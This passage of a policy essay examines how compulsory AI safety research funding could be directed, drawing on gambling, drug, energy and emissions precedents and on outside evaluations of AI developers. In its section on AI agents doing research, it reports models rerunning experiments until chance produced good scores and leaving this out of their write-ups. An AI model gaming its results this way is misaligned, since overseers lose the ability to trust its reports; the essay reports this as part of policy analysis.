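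Some academics wanted to bar researchers who had taken GambleAware's money for at least three years. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, replied that this would exclude nearly every established researcher in Britain, because GambleAware had been the main source of funds. Britain chose to manage conflicts case by case rather than impose a ban. A new AI safety grantmaker that refused anyone with past support from a developer would similarly lose many of the best applicants, and if it also refused anyone Coefficient had supported, it might have few left.

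The projects UKRI later funded suggest that the campaigners' fears were only partly justified. Many of its evidence reviews concern particular groups of gamblers, such as older people. Others examine restrictions on gambling advertising, sponsorship in sport, and how commercial practices cause harm.

Setting up the system took about a year even though UKRI already had staff, reviewers and grant rules, so a government that had to create a new AI grantmaker would probably wait longer. UKRI extended the deadline for the gambling harms research centre to November 2025, and ministers expected it to open in April 2026, according to a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025). It opened in May. By then UKRI had also funded 32 rapid evidence reviews, 19 research partnerships and four policy fellows, according to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research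 centre launches*. It is too early to judge the research.

### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Since 2005, Italy's medicines agency, AIFA, has funded clinical research with a levy on what drug companies spend on promotion. AIFA also regulates drugs, so it isn't strictly an external grantmaker. But researchers at public institutions propose the studies, and the companies that pay the levy have no control over the awards.

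The charge was originally 5% of promotional spending. AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* puts the current rate at 7% of that spending, excluding staff costs. Companies certify the amount themselves by the end of April each year. A company can lower its bill by promoting its drugs less, which the government might welcome. The AI equivalent would be a charge on capability research that paid for safety research, though it would give companies one more reason to mislabel their work.

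AIFA names broad subjects and invites proposals for non-commercial studies that companies have little reason to run, such as comparisons between existing drugs. One trial compared two kinds of clotting protein in previously untreated patients with severe haemophilia. Patients on the laboratory-made version developed antibodies that stop the treatment from working at an 87% higher rate than patients on the much cheaper version made from donated blood plasma.

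*Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero et al., 2016) followed up 62 rare-disease studies from the program's first three years. By November 2015, 39 of them (63%) had led to a publication. A survey of clinical trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada found that 59% led to a full publication over a longer period. AIFA's contracts required researchers to publish, which may have raised the publication rate. Of the 39 published studies, Traversa and colleagues classed four as potential breakthroughs, six as confirming a treatment and six as showing that a treatment did not work. The other 23 were promising but needed larger trials.

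Those categories rely on what each study's own researchers concluded, and the evaluation has no comparison group of similar studies with other funding. Still, 64 approved projects shared only €13.7 million, so four potential breakthroughs would be a good return. AIFA acted directly on the evidence in at least one case, by letting the national health service provide low-dose rituximab to patients with a rare complication of hepatitis C.

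The research was slow, with a median time from contract to publication of 74 months, a little over six years. Trials on patients with rare diseases take much longer than most AI experiments, but AI can change a lot in six years. ChatGPT did not exist six years before the end of 2026.

The programme also stopped and started. AIFA dropped the rare-disease calls after 2007, issued three more general ones in 2008, 2010 and 2012, and did not finish the last of these until March 2016, when the programme was on hold. Traversa and colleagues suspect that officials' doubts about the quality of independent research contributed. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026) counts nine calls and 282 studies up to 2018. AIFA (2025) quoted its president as saying that he had kept a promise to restart the calls. One of the 2025 calls was worth €17.8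 million.

Researchers went without grants in those years even though companies could not withdraw their money, because the law fixed what companies owed but not how often AIFA had to spend it. De Paola and colleagues, who work at the agency, also report that non-commercial trials of rare-disease treatments in Italy have been shrinking since 2022. New European rules on trials took effect in the same period, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the levy failed, but the irregular calls probably didn't help.

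### A pooled fund for AI assessments

Companies could also pool their money without a levy. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest this as a way to fund outside assessors, who test models and check developers' safety claims. They want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the energy company whose auditor earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

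Under their plan, each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The largest companies would each pay between $10 million and $50 million, close to what big American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, move them to a different developer after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. This would fix a weakness of the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

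Capital spending is a poor base for the plan's charge, since a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company has little capital spending. The plan's model for independent management is also weak. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute's early role in the AI Safety Fund, but Meridian had announced its closure a month before they published. They also want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the first money, and without a law the companies could later stop paying.

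The fund would pay for assessments, not research, which makes the choice easier. Every leading model needs an assessor, so the fund only has to decide who does the job. A research grantmaker must also decide which questions are worth studying, and donors have strong views about which ones are.

### Donors and competition among grantmakers

A donor can influence a field without interfering in particular awards, because researchers learn what a large funder likes and write proposals to match. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists restrictions on AI, including speed limits and off-switches, among his priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, favours research on cooperation between advanced AI systems and on the welfare of AI systems. These preferences can be useful. The 2024 survey of papers from the three leading developers found none on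 interacting AI systems, a subject Macroscopic supports.

Some donors also have a financial interest in a developer. Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic's predecessor among the other investors. A donor who still owns Anthropic shares gains when the company does well and might lose money if research delayed its products. Tallinn's support for restrictions on AI suggests that owning shares doesn't determine what a donor supports, but a grantmaker that handled compulsory funding should publish its donors' financial interests. Compulsory funding would also make the grantmaker less dependent on any one donor.

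A funder's preferences matter more when it provides a larger share of the money. Coefficient provided nearly three-quarters of the funding that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for 2025. If its staff misjudge a subject, researchers in that subject have few other funders to turn to, and those who depend on Coefficient's grants have good reason not to criticise it. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient's share will fall to a little over half in 2026, mainly because other funders are growing. Extrapolating from the first half of the year, it estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will direct about $350 million in 2026, up from just over $60 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs its programme on AI risks, so its entry makes funding less concentrated but gives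 an AI developer more influence.

Several grantmakers should make it harder for one donor's taste, or one officer's mistake, to shut out a good idea. If each of n grantmakers has an independent chance p of funding a proposal, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an excellent but unusual proposal has a 20% chance of being funded by any one grantmaker. With five grantmakers deciding independently, its chance rises to 67%. Bad proposals also become more likely to be funded. If each grantmaker has a 5% chance of mistakenly funding a project that mainly advances capabilities, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 23%. Competition therefore works best when a separate body has already ruled out projects that don't count as safety research.

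The calculation also assumes that the grantmakers judge independently, but many of them now share donors and advisers. Tallinn has given to the AI Safety Fund and to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that also has money from Moskovitz. Five funds that ask the same few experts for advice may all turn down the same proposal. A government that wanted variety could give part of the money to organisations outside the field, such as a national science funder, although their staff would know less about AI safety at first.

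Competition among grantmakers can also go wrong if developers choose which one receives their share, because grantmakers would then have to please developers to get any money. The law should divide the money among approved grantmakers by a fixed rule and let researchers choose where to apply.

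## Can outsiders direct research that has to run inside the developer?

An outside body can choose a study of an unreleased model and pay for it, but the researchers can't start until the developer gives them access. Some safety research avoids this problem because it is theoretical or uses small models that anyone can download. The rest needs models, training records or chips that only a few companies have. A developer can therefore influence a project even after somebody else has chosen it, and how much depends on who does the work.

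### What researchers need

Researchers test a model's behaviour by sending it prompts and studying the answers. For a released model, they need only an account and some money, but an ordinary account limits what they can test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, and two of Anthropic's best models refused one of its eight tasks. Models are even more likely to refuse tests for dangerous abilities, so researchers often need a version without the usual safeguards. They may also need the model's full written reasoning, and they need access before release if their results are to affect the release.

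To study a model's internal workings, researchers need its weights, or a tool that records and changes its internal activity without letting them copy the weights. They also need enough chips. In the invented study of whether a model recognises tests, the researchers asked for two million chip-hours, which would cost $5 million at the $2.50 per chip-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume.

Projects that change a model's training need the most access. Researchers need the training code, the data and versions of the model saved partway through training. They also need enough chips to train the model several times, because the result of a single comparison could be luck. Developers guard the code, data and saved versions closely because they would help a competitor build the same model.

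| Project | What researchers need | What outsiders can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | many queries, full reasoning, a version without safeguards | queries to released models |
| Studying internal workings | weights or a recording tool, and chips to run the model | models with published weights |
| Changing training | code, data, saved versions and many chips | small models and rented chips |

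OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free credits to query their models, but the credits generally don't let researchers see anything a paying customer couldn't. The British and American institutes have agreements that let them test some models before release, but a university team can't use those agreements. Fellowships bring individuals closer to a company's staff and material. Hasan Baig, for example, was an Anthropic fellow when he studied how well models judge safety proposals, and his study started from 93 proposals presented in the programme.

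No developer is known to let outside researchers routinely inspect or retrain its unreleased models. Most outsiders who want to do such work use models with published weights and hope the findings carry over.

### When the developer's staff do the work

The simplest arrangement is for an outside body to specify a study and the developer's staff to run it. No secrets leave the company, and the staff already know the tools. But the developer can delay the study by giving product work priority on the chips. It can also change the study's design. Staff might use last year's model, or 500 prompts instead of 10,000, and have a reasonable excuse for each change. The company can also hold back the results while its lawyers review them.

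A joint exercise in early 2026 had some of these problems, although it involved questions rather than experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI about the risk of losing control of their systems. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped run the exercise, describes it on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Each question had to relate obviously to that risk, so METR couldn't make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". The companies' lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

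According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and all of them could redact non-public information. METR kept control of the final text and showed the companies a draft as notice, not for approval. A legal mandate could remove the right to withdraw, but the problem with the questions would be harder to fix, because an outsider can't order a study of something it doesn't know exists.

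### When outside researchers work inside

Outsiders can learn much more if they work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace. Under this arrangement, METR first assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

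In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had little basis for concluding that the models might have crossed that threshold.

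METR's publication rights have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

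This was an assessment of records, so it provides little evidence about how a visiting team would fare with an experiment. A team that wanted to retrain a model would also need time on the developer's chips and help from its engineers, and the developer could delay both. The developer would find it harder to redesign the work, because the team would see the changes and could object.

Outside researchers also depend on the company's goodwill. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic argues that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. Even so, a team that hopes to return has a reason to avoid offending the company, and a legal right of access would weaken that reason.

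### When the developer donates compute

A developer could instead give chip time to an outside non-profit, as the AI Futures Project's plan would allow. Once the non-profit has the chips, it can design and schedule the research itself and publish what it finds. The developer could interfere mainly before then, by delivering the chips late or handing over its oldest hardware, which is what OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received.

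But chips don't provide access to a frontier model. A non-profit could use them to develop a new way of supervising AI systems or to study a model with published weights, but not to find out whether a particular unreleased model behaves differently during tests. If the developer donated credits for its own models instead of chips, it would still control which versions the researchers could use.

The amount would also be a problem, because few non-profits could use even a small part of it well. The hypothetical grant of 1.2 million chip-hours would cost $3 million at $2.50 an hour, so Anthropic's $890 million a year under a 5% floor would pay for almost 300 projects of that size.

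| Who does the work | Who can delay it | Who can redesign it | Who can withhold results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | developer | developer | developer |
| Outsiders inside the company | developer, through permissions and chips | mostly the outsiders | developer, through redactions |
| Non-profit with donated chips | developer, until it delivers the chips | non-profit | non-profit |

The table applies to laws that only require the developer to cooperate. A stricter law could set deadlines and make the developer get approval for any change to the design. That would help most when the developer's staff do the work, because outsiders would otherwise have no way to tell an honest technical problem from an excuse.

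### When AI agents do the work

AI agents could make studies much cheaper to carry out. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an attempt by the best model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The full 40 hours of chip time cost $100, about 1% of the expert's total but more than a third of the model's. As labour gets cheaper, who controls the chips will matter more than who controls the staff.

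Agents could also give outsiders more control. A panel could write the instructions and have an agent run the study on the developer's machines. The model weights would stay there, and the company couldn't undermine the project by assigning too few or inexperienced staff. The developer would still provide the agent and set its permissions. Someone would also have to choose the research question and judge whether the results were credible, and recent studies suggest that agents are much worse at these tasks than at running experiments.

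Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure judgement separately from coding, so they had the tested model propose experiments while a second model, the same in every test, wrote the code and reported the results. Each of the eight tasks was an AI research problem, such as choosing training data, with a clear score. The tested model had 40 hours on one chip to get the highest score it could. They also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and compared the model's result with the best human attempt.

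The comparison measured how much chip time experts and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert takes 20 hours and a model takes 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

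These tasks suited the models because each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts could see the scores, so 0.54 is a lower bound. The models were also worse at telling real improvements from random ones. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

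None of the 540 model submissions that were classified contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this may reflect the short tasks more than a lack of creativity. The test also gave everyone the problem, so it doesn't show who would be better at choosing one.

### Inventing a method and answering an open question

The research group Epoch AI set two models a harder task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave each model 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training method, then compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Claude Fable 5's method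 didn't improve performance at all.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will make it look about 1.5 points better on average. The comparison covers only one invention, but newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training also failed to match it fully.

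*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research where they had no score to improve. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra credits for chips. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

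The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the study gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

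The authors may have judged the papers harshly, because they knew that an AI had written them and they had their own answers to the same questions. Two papers are also a very small sample, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents discarded attractive claims that the evidence contradicted.

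The three studies used different models, but the agents did worse as the task became harder to score. The same pattern fits an experiment cited by the think tank IFP, in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Kirgis and colleagues classify that experiment among tasks that a program can score automatically.

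Models have improved since these tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that their research abilities are becoming harder to measure. The newest models still struggle with work that isn't easy to score. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task.

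### Advice from a developer's own model

A regulator or panel without enough experts may ask an AI model which projects to fund, but the best models come from the same developers whose research the regulator or panel is supposed to direct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how good such advice would be. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers rated one clearly better. Fable 5 chose that proposal 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance. Human researchers would choose it an estimated 77% of the time.

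The human figure is inflated because the test includes only pairs that researchers had rated confidently and at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussions and without that selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A panel would often have to choose between proposals much closer in quality, and both its members and a model might be of little help.

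Asking several models would probably not help much. If three models each had a 60% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 65% of the time. Reaching 77% would take thirteen models. Real models learn from much of the same text and probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

Specially trained models may give better advice. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models judged management research pitches barely better than chance, while models trained on journals' publication decisions did better. A regulator could train its own adviser this way, but a model trained on past funding decisions would learn the funders' prejudices along with their knowledge.

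A developer's model may also have a conflict of interest. Its training could lead it to favour the developer's preferred methods or understate the risks of the developer's products, even if nobody intended this. No known study has found such a bias in funding advice. But Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which would matter if agents wrote some of the proposals. A panel that bars a developer's employees from voting should not let the developer's model rank the proposals either.

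Models may be more useful for finding faults. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human authors later considered fatal, but listed them among minor complaints. A panel could read such a list and decide for itself which faults matter. The panel should use a rival company's model where it can, and hide which developer a proposal comes from.

The panel will need to be even more careful with results. It should fix the number of training runs in advance, require the agent's complete logs, and have someone outside the company repeat the most important experiments. These checks take skilled people and chips, so some of the money saved on labour should pay for them.

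### Secrecy and publication

Developers have real reasons to keep some research secret. Anthropic argues that disclosing information about its safety work could help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, such as how it trains its models. It said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is self-interested, but it is also a safety argument if a mandate is meant to slow the field down.

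Every outside body that holds secrets is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case. If dozens of grantees held unreleased models, some would probably have weaker security than METR.

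Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who gain less from fast progress than company employees do. And it lets others judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

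Secrecy can also make the research worse. For months during METR's exercise with the four companies, only a small group at METR could discuss the evidence. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many points it had missed. In a separate exercise, one METR employee had to hide his findings from his manager for three weeks.

Under a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, anyone could see the research that developers' staff can see and run any experiment they can run. Model weights and customer data would remain protected. Outsiders could then direct research without asking permission or guessing which questions to ask. Cotra supports the idea but admits that it would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. The group's narrower rule, that companies publish what they do with their safety compute, would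 give up much less of both.

How much secrecy a study needs depends on its subject. METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why, so its best evidence was information a competitor would want. A study of whether a model behaves differently during tests can usually report its prompts, method and main result without explaining how the company trained the model. A developer that wanted to redact most of such a study should have to give much better reasons.

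METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, a useful precedent for reports that need redactions. A panel deciding whether to fund a follow-up could use a similar table to see which conclusions other researchers can check and which it would have to take on trust.

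## Can the power to choose be divided?

Five bodies directed the invented study of whether a model recognises tests, each making one decision. Real programmes rarely divide the power that finely, but several have split it between companies, experts and governments. There are three main ways to do this. Each chooser can have its own share of the budget, one body can set the questions while another picks the projects, or a company can propose a plan that a public body may veto. Britain's energy regulator has used the first two, and the Volkswagen emissions settlement used a veto. Canada has divided its AI safety money between researchers and the government.

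### Three funds for Britain's energy networks

The companies that own Britain's power lines and gas pipes are mostly regional monopolies. The regulator, Ofgem, sets price controls that limit what they may charge for several years at a time. Customers pay for the companies' research through their bills.

Under Ofgem's Network Innovation Allowance, each company gets a fixed sum and chooses its own small projects. The Energy Networks Association's *Energy Innovation Summit* slides put the total at £278 million for the price control that began in 2021.

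For larger projects, Ofgem ran the Network Innovation Competition. Companies submitted bids, Ofgem's staff checked the bids against the rules, and a panel of outside experts evaluated them and advised Ofgem. The panel could recognise ordinary business presented as innovation. In one round, according to Networks' *Given the green light*, Ofgem turned down one project because the company should have been doing the work anyway, and another because something better would probably overtake it.

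But the panel could only judge the bids that companies submitted. In 2020 it received five, for about £65 million of the £70 million available (Ofgem, 2020). A year later it received three, for £19.92 million of the £40 million available (Ofgem, *NIC 2021 Expert Panel Recommendation Report*, 2021). A panel with three bids and twice the money requested can reject a bad project, but it has no better one to fund instead.

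In 2021 Ofgem launched the Strategic Innovation Fund, worth £450 million over five years, and took over the choice of questions by setting "innovation challenges" for companies to answer with project proposals. A public agency, Innovate UK, runs the fund. Independent assessors now score each application on eight criteria, and Ofgem's *Cycle 4 Alpha Funding Decision and Summary* (2026) lists their recommendations beside Ofgem's decisions, so anyone can see where Ofgem overruled them. Most projects start with a short feasibility study called Discovery, then compete again for Alpha, which tests the concept, and Beta, a large demonstration that can last about four years.

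Innovate UK's *Impact Report* (2026) evaluates the first five years of the agency's own programme, so its criticisms are more convincing than its praise. By January 2026 the fund had approved 299 of 426 applications and awarded £267.9 million.

Companies still answered in the way that suited them when the questions were set for them. Of the projects on making the network more resilient, 27.6% went from Discovery to Beta, compared with 13.3% of those on cleaner heating and transport. Innovate UK concludes that companies generally submit work that is close to their core business and saves them money, and neglect projects that benefit others. The fund had supported only 15 Discovery projects on heating and transport, but the explanation is plausible. An AI regulator that asked whether models behave differently during tests might likewise receive mostly proposals for making the tests cheaper.

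Some of the other problems came from dividing the work:

- The early challenges were too broad to produce ambitious projects. When Innovate UK tightened them, applicants asked for more flexibility.
- The yearly timetable for the three phases slowed good projects down. Since 2023, companies have been able to apply directly for Alpha or Beta.
- Companies pursued similar ideas through the fund and through their own allowances.
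- Awards fell from £106.2 million in the second round to £12.9 million in the fourth. Companies may have held projects back until the next price control, in the hope of better terms, although the fourth round was still partly open when Innovate UK counted.
- After a successful trial, there was often nobody in the company's day-to-day operations whose job was to put the result to use.

The last of these matters most for a safety share, because a company's research team can answer somebody else's question well and its product team can still ignore the answer. Innovate UK wants each company to name a person outside the research team, by the start of the Beta phase, who is responsible for using the result. An AI mandate could similarly require a developer to name the manager who would act on a finding.

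The benefits so far are mostly forecasts. Innovate UK estimates £31.3 billion in benefits by 2050 if every project is deployed and works as planned, with seven projects accounting for 71% of the total. It discounted the companies' own estimates, which often left out the cost of deployment. Applicants to a safety fund would have the same reason to exaggerate, and the benefits of safety research are harder to price than those of a new power line.

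The fund has another £500 million for the price control that began in 2026, and a taskforce now sets long-term missions, which Innovate UK calls "industry-led". The companies know the networks better than Ofgem does, so the missions may be more useful than the old challenges. But the change also gives the companies influence over choosing the questions, a role Ofgem had taken away from them.

### Volkswagen's charging network

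In 2016, after American regulators caught Volkswagen using software to cheat in emissions tests, a settlement required the company to spend $2 billion over ten years promoting electric cars, mainly by building public chargers. The settlement is a precedent for dividing control of compulsory spending, but it is little help in deciding how to choose good science, because the California part excluded research.

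The Volkswagen settlement gave regulators more control over investments in California than elsewhere. *Appendix C to Partial Consent Decree* (2016) makes Volkswagen "solely responsible for every aspect of selecting" the $1.2 billion of investments outside California. The federal Environmental Protection Agency could only check that the plans met the settlement's terms. For the $800 million in California, the state's Air Resources Board could reject all or part of a plan at its own discretion. No known study compares the results of the two arrangements.

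Several of the rules would suit an AI mandate. Volkswagen had to certify that its board had not approved the projects before the scandal and that no other law required them, so it could not count spending it had already planned. It nominated three audit firms and paid for the audit, but the federal government picked the firm, which had to agree not to work for Volkswagen for two years afterwards. AI companies, by contrast, choose their own auditors under the White House accord. If Volkswagen spent too little in the first two of the four 30-month cycles, it had to pay the shortfall as a penalty and still invest the missing money.

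CARB's veto power changed the first plan. According to its *VW ZEV Investments* page, CARB posted the plan in March 2017 and sent back a list of deficiencies in May. Volkswagen's subsidiary, Electrify America, submitted a supplement in June, and CARB approved the plan in late July. Planetizen's *Electrifying California* relays a report that the vote came only after the company had added charging stations in disadvantaged communities. The negotiation took about four months. That is a modest delay for a ten-year programme, but it would be a long one for a study of an AI model that its developer plans to replace within the year.

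CARB tended to defer to the company on harder questions. The fourth plan proposed $92 million for new stations and $80 million for upgrading old ones, at a time when drivers were complaining about broken chargers. CARB's *Staff Analysis of Electrify America's Cycle 4 Zero-Emission Vehicle Investment Plan* (2024) found good arguments for spending more on either, and concluded that the company's balance was reasonable. CARB had no strong view of its own and accepted the company's proposal, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

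Responsibility for repairs was also unclear. The campaign group Cool The Earth asked CARB to set enforceable standards for how often chargers must work and to decide which stations needed replacing. The staff replied that CARB had no authority to do either. Two weeks later, the board approved the plan but told the staff to negotiate better maintenance. CARB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the negotiated standards, which CARB approved in October 2024, after the new cycle had begun. The newest chargers must now work at least 90% of the time each day, and older ones 75%.

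Electrify America reported that its newest chargers were available 96.8% of the time in the second half of 2024, and its older ones 90.1%. But The Autopian's *Volkswagen EVs can now charge at Tesla stations* cites a 2025 Consumer Reports survey in which drivers had at least one problem in 35% of sessions at Electrify America, compared with 4% at Tesla. Both sets of figures could be right, because the survey counts any problem a driver has. An AI developer could similarly satisfy an agreed measure of safety work without solving the problem the measure was meant to address.

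A veto over a plan gives limited control over what the company does next. In the third cycle, CARB approved Electrify America's plan to spend $127 million on charging infrastructure and $25 million on electric transport projects around Long Beach. By the end of 2024, six months after the cycle ended, the company had recorded $160.7 million for infrastructure and only $1 million for Long Beach. Some of the difference may be due to accounting, because the company did open truck chargers there. Electrify America also committed to strive to spend at least 35% in poorer or more polluted communities. The public can't check this as closely as CARB can, because the company treats the exact figures as confidential and CARB can report only that the first two cycles exceeded 35%.

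The rules also allowed Volkswagen to serve its own interests. Chargers had to serve every brand, but *How Volkswagen turned from diesel pariah into electric gorilla* (Ferris, 2019) reported that rivals were suspicious of the company's very powerful chargers. No car on the road could use their full power, and Volkswagen's brands were building about half of the cars that established manufacturers were designing to use it. CARB had asked for faster chargers, so the choice served the public too. Rivals also complained that Electrify America paid so much rent for parking spaces that other companies could no longer compete. CARB's chair defended the company's good faith, and CARB approved its second plan.

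The spending did produce a large network. Tech Brew (2025) counted more than 4,800 charging ports across the country, second only to Tesla's. A veto, an audit and a penalty can make a reluctant company build something useful, even if the company also benefits.

### Canada's two streams

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 as part of a C$50 million investment in AI safety. The institute has two research streams, one investigator-led and one government-directed (Government of Canada, 2025). CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the investigator-led stream, and the National Research Council, a government body, leads the directed projects. CIFAR received C$27 million, which leaves at most C$23 million for the directed stream and everything else.

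CIFAR put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025, according to its report *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026). Ten of them received one-year grants of C$100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A grant of that size can support one or two postdoctoral researchers, but not a large experiment on a frontier model.

The investigator-led stream also has priorities. In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), the stream's co-directors said it would begin with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility of a far more intelligent AI threatening humanity's survival. A researcher who wanted to study that therefore couldn't rely on either stream. A year later, CIFAR widened its range by committing C$1 million to Britain's Alignment Project, which pays for four Canadian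 projects.

Two streams reduce the risk that one organisation's blind spot shapes all the research. They offer little protection from politics, because the same government pays for both and could cut both in one budget. Canada's example shows how to set up such a division, but we don't yet know whether it works, because there is no known evaluation of either stream.

### What each kind of division limits and adds

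Dividing the budget limits the damage one bad chooser can do. If a panel neglects control research, a developer or regulator can still fund it. But division also duplicates overhead, since each slice needs its own staff, reviewers and accounts, and funders may pay twice for similar work, as happened in Britain. Brazil, which also divides its compulsory energy research money by percentage, has to run several separate systems.

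Money from one slice can also replace money from another. Suppose a developer plans to spend ten units on studying whether its models recognise when they are being tested, and a panel then funds the same subject with ten units of its own. The developer can move its money to something more profitable, leaving the subject with no more funding than originally planned. A public list of planned projects would make this easier to notice but wouldn't prevent it.

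Dividing the work by stage keeps a company from both setting a question and judging the answer. It also lets each body do what it is good at, since a regulator may know which decisions it faces without knowing which research method is best. But every handover takes time, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the project. If five bodies each have an independent 90% chance of deciding well, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. When a project fails, each body can also blame another. The regulator may say that the panel chose the wrong team, while the panel may say that the question was impossible to answer.

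A veto requires the least competence from the regulator, because recognising an unacceptable plan is easier than devising a good one. It limits the worst choices but leaves the company to decide what to propose. It also causes delay and makes the regulator partly responsible for a plan it didn't write and may not be able to change later.

CARB's power to reject part of a plan is much stronger than a veto over the whole. Suppose a plan has nine projects that each do 5 units of good and one that does 10 units of harm. A regulator that can only accept or reject the whole plan gains 35 units by accepting it, so the company can include the harmful project without risking rejection. If the regulator can reject that project alone, it gains 45.

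### An illustration: dividing 100 units

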